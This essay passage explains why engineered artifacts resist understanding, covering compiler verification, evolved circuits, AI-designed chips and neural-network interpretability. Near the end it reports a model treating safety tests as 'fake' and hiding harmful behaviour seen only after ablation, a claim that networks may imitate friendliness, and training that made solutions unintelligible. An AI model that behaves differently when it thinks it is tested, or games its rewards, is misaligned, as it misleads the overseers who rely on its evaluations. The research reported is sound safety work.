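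Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs found over three years with Csmith, a tool that generates random test programs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently translated others into code that did the wrong thing. The silent errors are more worrying, since the programmer gets no warning and can find nothing wrong in the source code. The study did not measure how often they affect ordinary software, and Csmith's programs look nothing like the ones people write. The results do show that engineers who could read their compilers' source code, and knew what the compilers were supposed to do, still made many mistakes that their tests had missed.

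One of the compilers was CompCert, which Xavier Leroy and his colleagues in France had built with a machine-checked proof that, roughly, the compiled program does only what the C source code allows. At first Csmith found errors in CompCert too, but they came from parts outside the proof or from the proof's description of the processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. As a result, CompCert produced instructions with numbers too large to fit.

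The other compilers also had many errors in the middle stage, where a compiler improves an intermediate version of the program. CompCert had none there. *A clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019) quotes this result from the paper. By early 2011, the Utah team could no longer find any program that CompCert's development version translated wrongly, despite using about six years of processor time. Random testing cannot prove that no errors remain, but the proof had apparently eliminated the kind of error it covered.

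CompCert produces slower programs because each optimization needs a proof, which makes it more work to add. John Regehr, who helped write Csmith, described CompCert on his blog as "lightly optimizing" compared with GCC and commercial compilers.

By 2026, verified compilation was an established technique, but most software still came from compilers without a complete proof, including GCC and LLVM. CompCert's proof, written in Rocq (called Coq until 2025), does not cover the final steps of assembling and linking the machine code, and its developers build CompCert with an unverified compiler. CakeML is a compiler for a language in the ML family. Its developers ran it on its own source code inside a theorem prover, so their proof also covers the machine code of the compiler people use, which is the part Thompson's lecture had put in doubt.

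For the big compilers, researchers have mostly tried to prove smaller claims. The tool Alive2 compares a piece of code before and after LLVM optimises it and tries to prove that the change was allowed. In 2024 and 2025, other groups published automated proofs about the rules for choosing instructions in Cranelift, a compiler used to run WebAssembly programs. These checks don't cover the whole compiler, but engineers can apply them to existing compilers instead of writing a new one around a proof.

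### Why people can still follow the chain

A programmer can usually explain a compiled program without reading its instructions, because the names and structure in the source code show what each part is for. The compiler discards much of this information. A firm that loses its source code has Hillis's problem, because it still has every instruction in the compiled program but no account of what the parts are for.

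The source code can serve as an explanation only if it has a precise meaning. Wheeler could say that tcc handled negative numbers incorrectly because the C standard specifies what the result must be. Without the standard, he would have known only that two compilers gave different results. Where the standard leaves a program's behavior undefined, two compilers may treat the program differently and both conform to the standard. A request in ordinary language leaves much more open, so code generated from one lacks the safeguard of a precise specification.

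People must also be able to check that the compiler's translation preserves the program's meaning. GCC has millions of lines of code, and probably nobody understands all of it. But each optimisation has to leave the program's meaning unchanged, so an engineer can check the rule for optimising division by 10 without knowing how the compiler assigns registers.

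## Evolved circuits: a working chip its maker could not explain

A compiler follows rules that people wrote, but in the mid-1990s Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, produced a circuit without such rules. He let a computer wire part of a chip at random, measured how well each version worked, and bred new versions from the best ones. The final circuit worked with remarkably few components, but Thompson could not explain how.

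### Telling two tones apart

In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that software can rewire. It has a grid of small cells. Each cell takes signals from its four neighbours, combines them by a simple logical rule, and passes signals on. Thompson used a 10 × 10 corner of the grid. Eighteen bits of memory set each cell's rule and connections, so 1,800 bits specified a whole circuit. No setting could damage the chip, so the computer could test any of them.

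The circuit had to distinguish two tones, both square waves, which switch back and forth between a high and a low voltage. One repeated 1,000 times a second (1 kHz) and the other 10,000 times (10 kHz). The output had to stay at 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. This would be easy with a clock, the steady pulse that digital circuits use to keep time, or with a few timing components outside the chip, but Thompson allowed neither, and many people thought the task was impossible. A signal takes less than 5 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) to pass through a cell, so even a path through all 100 cells would delay it by less than half a microsecond (a millionth of a second). That is far shorter than the time each wave stays high, which is 50 microseconds for the 10 kHz wave and 500 for the 1 kHz wave.

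The computer began with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. It loaded each one onto the real chip, played ten half-second tones, five of each kind in random order, and took a reading proportional to the average output voltage during each tone. Leaving out a scaling factor, the score was:

|*k*₁ × (sum of the 1 kHz readings) − *k*₂ × (sum of the 10 kHz readings)|

The vertical bars mean that the sign doesn't matter, so either tone could produce the high output. The constants *k*₁ and *k*₂ differ by less than 1%, but Thompson needed that difference. A circuit that copies its input to its output is high half the time for either tone, so it ought to score zero. But small measurement effects made its two sums slightly unequal, and when the constants were equal, the search got stuck on these useless circuits. Thompson adjusted the constants until such circuits scored zero. An earlier objective, based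 only on whether the output counted as high or low, had failed because small improvements did not raise the score.

To make each new generation, the computer kept the best string unchanged and bred the other 49 from parents chosen by rank. It often spliced two parents together, and it flipped an average of 2.7 bits in each new string. Each test took five seconds, so 5,000 generations took two to three weeks. In that time the computer ran about 250,000 tests, a tiny number compared with the roughly 10⁵⁴² possible settings.

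None of the first 50 circuits responded to the tones. After 220 generations, the best one mostly copied its input. By generation 1,100 the output stayed almost steady at 5 volts for the 1 kHz tone, but by 1,400 this behaviour had given way to very strange waveforms. Thompson thought the outputs at generation 2,550 would seem "utterly absurd" to a digital designer. But they improved, and the last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100.

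The waveforms looked absurd because the cells were not working as logic gates. Each cell consists of a few transistors that amplify so strongly that the output normally goes fully high or fully low. Designers follow rules that give the cells time to settle, so they can ignore the voltages in between. Thompson's objective didn't require circuits to follow these rules, so the search could use anything the transistors did.

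### The cells that mattered

To find which cells the circuit used, Thompson first traced the wires and removed everything that had no path to the output, about half the circuit. A program then picked cells at random, fixed each one at a constant value, and left it fixed if the score did not fall. Thompson checked for influences too small for the program to detect by watching the output on an oscilloscope for several minutes at a time, and found that only 32 cells affected the output.

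Some of the 32 cells had no path to the output. When Thompson held certain of these cells in one corner constant, the circuit only produced a few unwanted pulses or reacted slightly late. When he held another constant, the circuit almost stopped working, even though that cell's own result was not sent anywhere. He suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling, in which a changing signal in one wire disturbs another nearby.

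Thompson was therefore in a worse position than Hillis. The instructions in Hillis's sorting programs fully determined what the programs did, whichever computer ran them. Thompson had all 1,800 bits, but his circuit's behaviour also depended on physical properties of the chip that the bits did not describe.

### Heat and a different part of the chip

The circuit worked perfectly at the temperatures the chip experienced during the experiment, which stayed within about 5 °C of 31 °C. It also handled tones that were not used to evolve it, with a steadily high output for anything above 4.5 kHz and a steadily low output for anything below 1.6 kHz. Thompson then heated the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows. The circuit made brief errors on the 10 kHz tone when hot and on the 1 kHz tone when cold. It could measure time only by the speed of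 its own components, which changes with temperature.

Thompson also loaded the final population into a different 10 × 10 region of the same chip. The best circuit's score fell by about 7%, but another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there. After 100 more generations, the search had restored perfect performance.

That repair is quick in a laboratory but slow in a factory, where the manufacturer might have to repeat it for every chip. At five seconds a test, 100 generations of 50 circuits take about seven hours. Thompson proposed changing the test. He planned to score each candidate on about ten chips from different batches at once, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that only circuits that worked under all these conditions would score well. Cattle breeders did something similar when they added fertility to the selection index. Thompson admitted that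 success was not certain, since no test could include every combination of conditions.

### What conventional design gives up

Thompson argued that engineers accept limits on their circuits so that they can understand them. Designing his circuit on paper would require working with equations for the electrical and electromagnetic interactions of every piece of metal and silicon in it. Nobody can do that, so engineers divide a system into simple parts, as Flint's designers do, and restrict how the parts interact. The clock is one such restriction, and so is the rule that a cell must settle at a one or a zero.

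These restrictions rule out most of what the silicon can do. A search that measures real circuits doesn't need them, because it doesn't have to predict how a candidate will behave. Thompson thought it reasonable to claim that his circuit used much less silicon than a human designer would need for the same task, though he conceded that a genius might prove him wrong. The comparison is also a little unfair, because a human designer would have produced a circuit that worked on any chip of that type and over a wider range of temperatures, which would have required some of the extra silicon.

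### An incomplete explanation

Thompson later returned to the circuit with Paul Layzell, a colleague at Sussex. They considered an engineer who only wants a circuit that works and doesn't care how. That engineer still needs a reason to believe it will keep working, and five-second tests provide little. If a circuit failed at random about once an hour, a single test would have roughly a 1 in 700 chance of catching it. Even a simple circuit with feedback can behave normally for a long time and then suddenly change without any outside cause.

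Thompson and Layzell warned that an evolved circuit might not divide into parts with distinct functions. They therefore asked more specific questions about what the circuit would do, rather than what each part was for. They measured its power consumption, brought internal signals out to a pin one at a time, simulated it, rebuilt it from separate chips, and looked through the record of its ancestors. Sometimes the extra wiring for a measurement changed the circuit's behaviour or stopped it working.

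When researchers drew the circuit as ordinary logic gates, they found three parts. Parts A and B contain feedback loops, in which a gate's output affects its own input. But in many of the gates, one input can settle the output by itself. An OR gate, for example, gives 1 whenever either input is 1. Each time the incoming tone goes high, a cascade of these gates fixes every signal in A and B within 20 nanoseconds, which breaks the loops. Part C keeps the output steady.

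Further tests showed that the output changes only just after the input goes from high to low. The circuit could classify even a single high pulse as long or short within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse's end. It was somehow measuring the pulse's length, yet its power consumption fell to the resting level while the pulse lasted. Thompson and Layzell checked at least one signal in every feedback loop during that time and found no activity. They also built a detector on the same chip to catch any very brief pulses they might have missed, and it recorded none.

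Neither the simulation nor the rebuilt version ever worked. Studying the first ancestor to respond to the tones helped more. After a pulse, it oscillated at one of two frequencies, depending on how long the pulse had been. Similarly, part A of the final circuit starts to oscillate when the pulse ends, and the first tenth of a microsecond of that oscillation depends on the pulse's length. Parts B and C turn the difference into a steady high or low output. Thompson and Layzell understood this second stage well enough to simulate it. They also found that the unconnected cells all lay on or beside the wires from A to the other parts, where they slightly altered delays that had to be exactly right.

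The researchers never found out how the chip stored the length of the pulse. They ruled out hidden activity in the circuit and the chip's own heating, among other things. They guessed that an unintended capacitance somewhere in the chip slowly charged or discharged during the pulse.

Thompson and Layzell could still answer the engineer's question about long-term behaviour. Every cycle of the tone forces the logic back into the same state, at least 1,000 times a second, so a fault has little chance to build up from one cycle to the next. They concluded that the circuit was very unlikely to go wrong after a long period of normal operation. Like Flint's argument for the short sorting program, this argument covers cases that nobody has tested and doesn't require a complete explanation. It is weaker than Flint's, though, because something on the chip carries the length of the pulse through the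 reset, so the reset can't erase everything. It also doesn't cover a chip that ages or overheats.

### The oscillator that became a radio

In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, Bird and Layzell describe an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady repeating signal. Engineers normally set an oscillator's frequency with a capacitor, but Layzell wanted a 25 kHz oscillator made only from ten transistors and a board of programmable switches. Random networks of transistors hardly ever oscillate, so he also rewarded any strong output, even noise, to give the search somewhere to start.

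Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well, but the researchers saw on an oscilloscope that they did not oscillate steadily. These circuits were amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory, and the signals stayed steady enough during the two-millisecond test to earn a good score. The metal tracks on the circuit board acted as an aerial.

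Once Bird and Layzell knew what to look for, they could explain the radio quite well. They had less success explaining the oscillators that worked as intended. Replacing the transistors with others of the same type changed the frequency by as much as 30%, and simulated versions didn't oscillate. One group of oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. In earlier experiments, some circuits had worked only while the measuring oscilloscope was attached, because it gave them a path to ground.

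More testing on the same bench would not have revealed any of this, because the computers, the soldering iron and the oscilloscope were always there. To discover it, the engineers had to understand the circuits or move them somewhere else.

Harding, Miller and Rietman describe another drawback in *Evolution in Materio*. Engineers cannot design new systems around the chip properties that such circuits use, because nobody fully knows what those properties are. Someone who understood how Thompson's chip stored the length of a pulse might build a cheap timer from the same effect. Without that knowledge, anyone who wants another such circuit has to run another search. Harding and his colleagues were optimistic about further searches. They took Thompson's result as a reason to try other materials, and evolved a device that used a liquid crystal display to tell tones apart.

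### An antenna for three satellites

NASA showed that an evolved design could pass the tests required for real equipment. Its Space Technology 5 mission needed a small antenna for each of three satellites. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) reports that the evolved antenna looked like a twisted paper clip, with five sharp bends and one gradual one, and fitted into a cubic inch. Evolving it took ten hours on 35 computers.

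NASA's team used two evolutionary algorithms, which described the shape of an antenna in different ways, and built the best design from each. Hornby, Lohn and Linden report that both outperformed the mission contractor's hand-designed antenna, a quadrifilar helix, in which four wires wind around a common axis. The satellites' planned orbit then changed, which changed the antenna requirements, so the team adjusted the objective and ran the search again. According to SpaceNews' *NASA artificial intelligence (AI) software*, the new design took less than a month. *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas* records that the satellites went into orbit on 22 March 2006.

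Harding and his colleagues are right that engineers who don't understand a design cannot adapt it by reasoning. In this case, they could instead turn the new requirements into a score and search again. Some loss of understanding is tolerable if the search takes little time and effort and the score measures everything that matters.

Jason Lohn, who led the group at NASA, told Salon that some electrical engineers just wanted a black box that did the job, while others needed to understand what was inside. He could not really help the second group because "a lot of times, we don't know what's in there." But he also called conventional antenna design a "black art" (the phrase Backus used about programming before FORTRAN) that people learn by trial and error, so the understanding that evolution replaced may not have been very deep.

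An antenna is also much safer to treat as a black box than Thompson's circuit. It is a piece of bent wire with no memory, so its behaviour won't change after a month of use unless something damages it. Engineers can measure how strongly it radiates in each direction at the frequencies the satellite will use, and those measurements cover most of what they need to know.

NASA's search also ran in simulation. Bird and Layzell complain that a simulated circuit can only interact with its surroundings in ways the programmer has provided for, so it could never have turned into a radio. That limitation is useful to an engineer who wants a dependable antenna, because a simulated antenna cannot come to depend on a soldering iron. But it can still depend on a mistake in the simulator, so NASA had to build and test the real antenna. Such mistakes are common enough that *The Surprising Creativity of Digital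 Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) devotes one of its four categories of surprising results to searches that exposed bugs.

### Wireless chips that look like QR codes

Engineers have since applied the same approach to the chips that send and receive signals in phones, satellites and car radar. At the frequencies these chips use, the shape of a piece of metal on the chip strongly affects how signals pass through it. Kaushik Sengupta, a professor of electrical engineering at Princeton, calls these chips "fundamentally handcrafted" (Princeton University, 2025). A designer usually starts from a familiar arrangement of metal parts and adjusts it over many rounds of simulation. The abstract for *AI-Enabled End-to-End RF and RFIC Design*, a talk at the International Microwave Symposium (2026), argues that there is no reason to think this manual approach is optimal.

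Sengupta's group starts with the behaviour it wants and uses software to search for a metal pattern that produces it. Engineers describe this behaviour with scattering parameters, which give the strength and timing shift of a signal at each port, or connection point, after it enters through one of them. The pattern might be a grid of small squares, each either metal or empty. Even a 16 × 16 grid has 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, possible patterns, and simulating each one accurately is slow. *A Survey on the Symbiosis of Artificial Intelligence and Terahertz Networks* (2026) explains that the group therefore trained a neural network to predict a pattern's scattering parameters quickly. The search uses these predictions to compare candidates.

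People don't fully understand the network that judges the patterns, and they don't understand the patterns either. In an article quoted in Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones*, Sengupta compares one amplifier's layout to "an arbitrary pattern or perhaps a QR code". In Electronics Online's *Researchers leverage AI for wireless chip design*, he says of such structures, "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better."

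The chips work. An early paper from the group, *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers*, reports a measured bandwidth of 30 to 94 GHz. The group later added reinforcement learning, which improves a program through trial and reward, so that software chose the circuit's overall architecture as well as its metal parts. The survey describes power amplifiers for 30 to 120 GHz designed this way, followed by low-noise amplifiers, which strengthen faint incoming signals.

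How much better they work is less certain. Boing Boing's summary says the prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency. Electronics For You is more cautious, reporting that the layouts matched those of experienced engineers and sometimes outperformed them. Both describe prototypes that the group built to demonstrate its own method.

Other groups have built and measured chips or amplifiers like these. USC Viterbi's *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (2026) describes amplifiers from the University of Southern California with more than 30% power efficiency on chips smaller than a grain of rice. In *Inverse Design of Compact and Wideband Inverted Doherty Power Amplifiers*, Zhou, Chang and colleagues (2026) combined a neural network with simulated evolution to design part of a Doherty amplifier, a type that stays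 efficient below full power. Between 1.9 and 2.5 GHz, their prototype was 51% to 63% efficient at peak power and 48% to 54% efficient at a quarter of that.

The evolved part of that amplifier combines the power of two amplifying branches, corrects their timing, matches the circuit to its load, and varies the load that the transistors work into. Zhou and his colleagues put all four functions into a single patterned piece of metal. This helps make the amplifier compact, but it means the metal can't be divided into areas that each perform one function, such as correcting the timing.

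An engineer can rerun the simulation to find out what would happen if one square of metal were missing, but can't look at the pattern and see roughly what would happen without calculating it. That ability is what de Regt means by understanding. The physics itself is not mysterious, though. As long as signals enter and leave only through the ports, the scattering parameters fully describe how the metal affects the rest of the circuit, and engineers can measure them across the whole frequency band. Thompson's circuit had no such boundary, since some of its cells affected others they weren't connected to.

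Simulation alone is not enough even here. *Simulator-Refined Diffusion for Radio-Frequency Inverse Design* (2026), which applies a related method to circuit boards, warns that simulation error may still affect its results and calls for expert review and physical tests before anyone relies on them.

Engineers may not always have to accept an unreadable layout. *K-TRAIL* (2026) cites a 2026 conference paper by Sengupta's group on low-noise amplifiers with a "controllable architectural style from classical to non-intuitive". If designers can choose either style, they should be able to make both versions to the same specification and measure how much performance the readable one gives up. Thompson could only argue that this tradeoff between understanding and performance exists.

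### Learning from what a search finds

People sometimes come to understand a search's result afterward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases in which AI systems surprised the researchers who built or studied them. In several, as with the evolved radio, a system earned a high score without doing what people wanted. Others were real discoveries, as when a program proposed quantum optics experiments that researchers first dismissed as impossible and later validated.

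The best-known case is from the board game Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo, playing the champion Lee Sedol, made a move so unusual that some players thought its operator had misplaced the stone. Players are usually taught to make this move, a "shoulder hit", on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo played it on the fifth. David Silver, who helped create the program, says that players now accept the idea as part of Go knowledge. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, rediscovered the standard corner sequences that people had developed over many centuries, then abandoned some of them for its own, which professionals now study.

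Collections like this can't show how often people learn something from a search, because their authors pick the surprising cases. Lehman and colleagues, for instance, chose 32 stories from 90 submissions. Go is also unusually easy to learn from, because its rules are simple and complete, and a player can try a strange move on any board and see what follows. Thompson and Layzell could not test the evolved circuit's timing trick that way, because it stopped working when they tried to build it from other parts.

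## Neural networks: a known training method and an unknown product

Thompson and Layzell never got the evolved circuit to work in a simulator, because it depended on the physics of a particular chip. A neural network, by contrast, is a long calculation, and anyone who has its numbers can repeat it on another computer with nearly the same result. But only 32 cells mattered in Thompson's circuit, while the networks behind today's chatbots have billions of numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers alone what a network will do.

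### How training works

These numbers are the network's weights. The training objective is to minimize the loss, which measures how wrong the network's outputs are.

Suppose a network has a single weight, *w*, and multiplies its input by it. For an input of 2, the right output is 6. If *w* starts at 1, the output is 2, and the squared error is (2 − 6)² = 16. The slope of this loss, or how fast it changes as *w* increases, is:

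2 × (2*w* − 6) × 2 = −16

The minus sign means that a larger *w* would lower the loss, so training increases *w* by a small fraction of the slope. If the fraction is 0.05, *w* becomes 1 + 0.05 × 16 = 1.8, the output becomes 3.6 and the loss falls to 5.76. The next correction takes *w* to 2.28 and the loss to about 2.07. After many more corrections, *w* settles very close to 3.

A language model is a network that predicts text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The loss is low if the token that came next in the text had a high probability. For each batch of text, the training program calculates a slope for every weight, then adjusts all the weights slightly. Developers later train the model to follow instructions, partly using people's ratings of its answers.

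Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion weights. Reading them at one per second would take nearly 13,000 years. The model has 126 layers. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, estimates that the model takes about 500 sequential steps to produce each token. Each step consists of a huge number of parallel calculations.

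Developers know the training procedure, the data and the final weights. In *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, the cognitive scientist Sean Trott describes two things they don't know. First, they lack a thorough account of which abilities a model will pick up as it learns to predict words. Nobody trained language models specifically to keep track of what a character in a story knows, yet their predictions are sensitive to it. Second, developers don't know how the weights produce a given behaviour. Trott imagines engineers adjusting a machine of cogs and levers until it gives off the right patterns of exhaust fumes. They are surprised to find that it can also drive, and though they can inspect every cog, they don't know which ones steer it.

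A reviewer once criticised one of Trott's papers on the grounds that researchers already know, more or less, how these models work. Researchers do know the arithmetic, and they know that each correction to a weight was meant to lower the loss on some batch of text. But a complete record of the corrections wouldn't show what role a weight plays.

### Is AI grown or built?

Soares and Yudkowsky, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, say that AI is grown rather than built. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has made the same comparison. Trott explains its appeal by describing a gardener, who chooses the seeds, soil and water but cannot directly control how a plant grows. Developers design the training program and choose the data, the objective, the network's layout and its starting weights. The program then searches for the final weights, and developers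 don't choose the mechanisms that this search produces.

Training a neural network is more like breeding than gardening, because developers and breeders both select by results. Pigeon breeders who selected for short beaks also got small feet, and developers who train a model to predict words also get abilities they didn't ask for. Breeders can arguably predict more, since they can at least use the breeder's equation to estimate how much the trait they select for will change.

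However, breeders must wait for chance to produce a better animal, whereas training calculates which way to move each weight. *Deep Differences* strongly emphasizes this difference. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, and natural selection can add very little information to it in a generation. Soares and Yudkowsky suggest that evolution therefore had to find simple solutions, and that making people genuinely friendly was a simple way to make them seem friendly. A network has room for a vast number of conversational patterns, so it could imitate friendliness without being friendly. This is speculative, and they acknowledge that biologists are still guessing at how human friendship evolved. But it shows that people who call AI "grown" needn't expect it to turn out like an animal. The supplement also warns against general biological analogies.

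The comparison also fails because researchers have much better access to a network than to an animal. They can record every value inside it, change one, and run the same input again. They can save the weights throughout training, or repeat the training with one thing changed, as Gatmiry and colleagues did when they varied only the starting weights of their sorting networks. A breeder can't raise the same cow twice, and even attaching a wire to Thompson's circuit could change its behaviour. Developers can therefore do more than watch from outside, even if some people take "grown" to mean otherwise. Trott has mixed feelings about the metaphor because it doesn't convey what people fail to understand, or why, so he plans to state both directly.

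### Addition on a circle

Interpretability researchers use this access to work out what a trained network computes internally. In one small case, they recovered almost the whole mechanism. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. This works like adding hours on a clock, except that the count returns to 0 at 113. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs of numbers.

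They found that the network represents each number as an angle on a circle and adds two numbers, *a* and *b*, by adding their angles. It then gives every possible answer, *c*, a score. The score is a weighted sum of terms of this form:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), where *w* = 2π*k*/113

Here *w* is an angle rather than a weight. The frequency *k* is the number of times the numbers from 0 to 112 go around the circle. This network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

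The method is easier to follow modulo 7, where *w* = 2π*k*/7. If *a* = 5 and *b* = 4, the sum is 9, which leaves a remainder of 2. For *c* = 2, each term is therefore:

cos(2π*k*/7 × (5 + 4 − 2)) = cos(2π*k*) = 1

The right answer gets the top score at every frequency because its cosine is 1, the highest value a cosine can have. For any other answer, the angle isn't a whole number of turns, so the cosine is lower.

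| Answer *c* | *a* + *b* − *c* | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 4 | 5 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 | 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 6 | 3 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

With only one frequency, the closest wrong answers score 0.62. That rises to about 0.998 with 113 possible answers, almost as high as the right answer's score. Using several frequencies together clearly separates the right answer from the wrong ones, because a wrong answer that scores high at one frequency scores low at others.

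The network gets the cosine of the sum from a formula in school trigonometry:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

The network's first stage turns each number into sines and cosines, and its middle stages combine them. The last stage uses a similar formula to compare the result with each *c*.

The formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores, but a formula can fit a network's outputs without describing what happens inside, so Nanda and colleagues also altered the network. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores made them much worse, while removing everything except those five reduced the loss by 70%. They also replaced 433 of the 512 units in the middle stage with simple formulas based on sines and cosines, which raised the loss by only 3% and didn't affect accuracy.

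This explanation was more useful for understanding how the network had learned than for deciding whether to trust it, since Nanda and colleagues could test all 12,769 pairs. The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the other pairs until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when it suddenly improved. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. By tracking the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues found that the circle mechanism had formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while the test results barely changed. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as the network lost the weights it had used to memorise the training pairs.

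The training procedure also pushed the weights towards zero, and the circle mechanism could solve the task with smaller weights than memorisation required. Without this pressure, or something similar, the networks only memorised. In this case the pressure favoured a mechanism that people could understand, although nobody had added it for that purpose.

The analysis took a lot of manual work, and the result may not apply to another network. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that researchers found different mechanisms for the same task when they changed the network's layout or training settings.

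Networks trained on multiplication modulo a prime number seemed less interpretable, because they appeared to use every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that researchers had analysed these networks with mathematics suited to addition. According to the paper, the network turns multiplication into addition by working with exponents, much as people once did with tables of logarithms. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Dividing 3⁵ by 7 leaves 5, and dividing 3⁴ by 7 leaves 4. To multiply 5 by 4, we can add the exponents to get 3⁹. The remainders repeat every six powers, so 3⁹ leaves the same remainder as 3³, which is 6. Multiplying directly gives 20, which also leaves 6. The paper analysed the weights in terms of exponents and found only a few frequencies again. The network had been opaque to people who used the wrong mathematics, which fits Humphreys'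 view that opacity is relative to a person and a time.

### What researchers can read in a large model

Nobody has explained a large language model this fully. Researchers have identified some components that recur in many models, such as induction circuits, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict the word that followed it. If an article has mentioned Adrian Thompson, an induction circuit makes "Thompson" more likely after the next "Adrian". But Trott cautions that researchers generally can't be certain they have identified a circuit's function correctly.

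By 2025, Anthropic had traced some of the steps by which its model Claude 3.5 Haiku planned rhymes and combined facts. The researchers concluded that describing the model's workings faithfully would apparently require an overwhelmingly large diagram of causes and effects. In July 2026, the company published a method for the simpler task of looking for concepts that a model is using but that don't appear in its output.

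*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes a method called the Jacobian lens. For each token, a language model keeps a long list of numbers that every layer updates. The researchers measured how a small change to these numbers at a given layer would affect the model's output at that point and later in the text, then averaged the effects over 1,000 passages. They use these averages to convert the numbers at any layer into a ranked list of words that the model has become more likely to output. Averaging picks out concepts the model could produce words for in many contexts, even if it isn't about to do so in the current one.

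One of their prompts was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the lists for the middle layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the component for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. They made similar swaps on 50 prompts that required an unstated intermediate fact. The answer changed to fit the new concept in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

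They also tested whether different parts of the network rely on the same component. If they do, swapping France for China should change the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. In 192 swaps involving countries, months, animals and numbers, the model gave the expected answer 76 times, or about 40%. Doubling the strength of the swap raised the count to 101. Swaps worked best for countries and badly for numbers, either because the model handles small numbers differently or because the lens doesn't detect them.

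The components the lens can read never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in a layer's numbers. The word lists for roughly the first third of the layers were mostly noise. The basic method also misses concepts that take more than one token to name.

Still, these components affect the model's answers more than their small share of the variation suggests. In another experiment, the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the model's representation of each item into a readable part, which held 6% to 7% of the variation, and the rest. Replacing only the readable part with another item's put that item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they replaced the rest instead.

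Much of what the model does well doesn't depend on the readable part, though. In one test, the researchers gave it a passage in Spanish and swapped the component for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. The model also broke lines at about the right width without a character count appearing in the word lists, although one did appear when they asked how long the line was. The lens therefore reveals little about how the model writes fluent Spanish or breaks lines.

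Even when the method works, it shows intermediate results but not how the network calculates them. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lists for Opus 4.5 showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers. We can follow the order of the calculation, but we still don't know how the network doubles 21. Nanda and colleagues explained that kind of step in their much smaller network.

This partial knowledge has practical uses. In some safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lists, a sign that the model was treating the situation as a test. Removing these components could bring out harmful behaviour that was absent from the model's normal replies, so judging it by those replies alone would have made it seem safer than it was.

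The researchers also used their account to predict the effect of a new kind of training. They reasoned that if a model works with concepts it is disposed to mention, training it to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect should improve its behaviour even when nobody interrupts. The model's behaviour did improve, and most of the improvement disappeared when the researchers removed the concepts the training had added. De Jong and De Haro expect a designer to be able to predict how a change to a system will alter its behaviour, so this result is better evidence of understanding than a plausible list of words.

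The researchers say the lens captures the underlying structure only approximately. Anthropic also has an interest in the results, because it developed the method and tested it on its own models. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces comments that the company invited from outside experts, including two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory behind the paper's title. That theory holds that the brain makes a small part of its activity available to many processes at once. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, explain that they exchanged several rounds of comments with Anthropic's Jack Lindsey, and that the paper changed partly in response to their questions. This scrutiny is useful, but it isn't an independent repetition of the experiments. *J-Space* (2026),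 a community article on the AI platform Hugging Face, treats the publicity with caution and points out that people have announced several times before that they could read a model's mind.

### Correct answers that are hard to check

Another way to understand a model's answer is to have it write out its working. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI found that training can make this working harder to follow. They rewarded a model from the GPT-4 family only for correct answers to school arithmetic problems. Its accuracy rose, but it began to solve each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible even when the answers were right.

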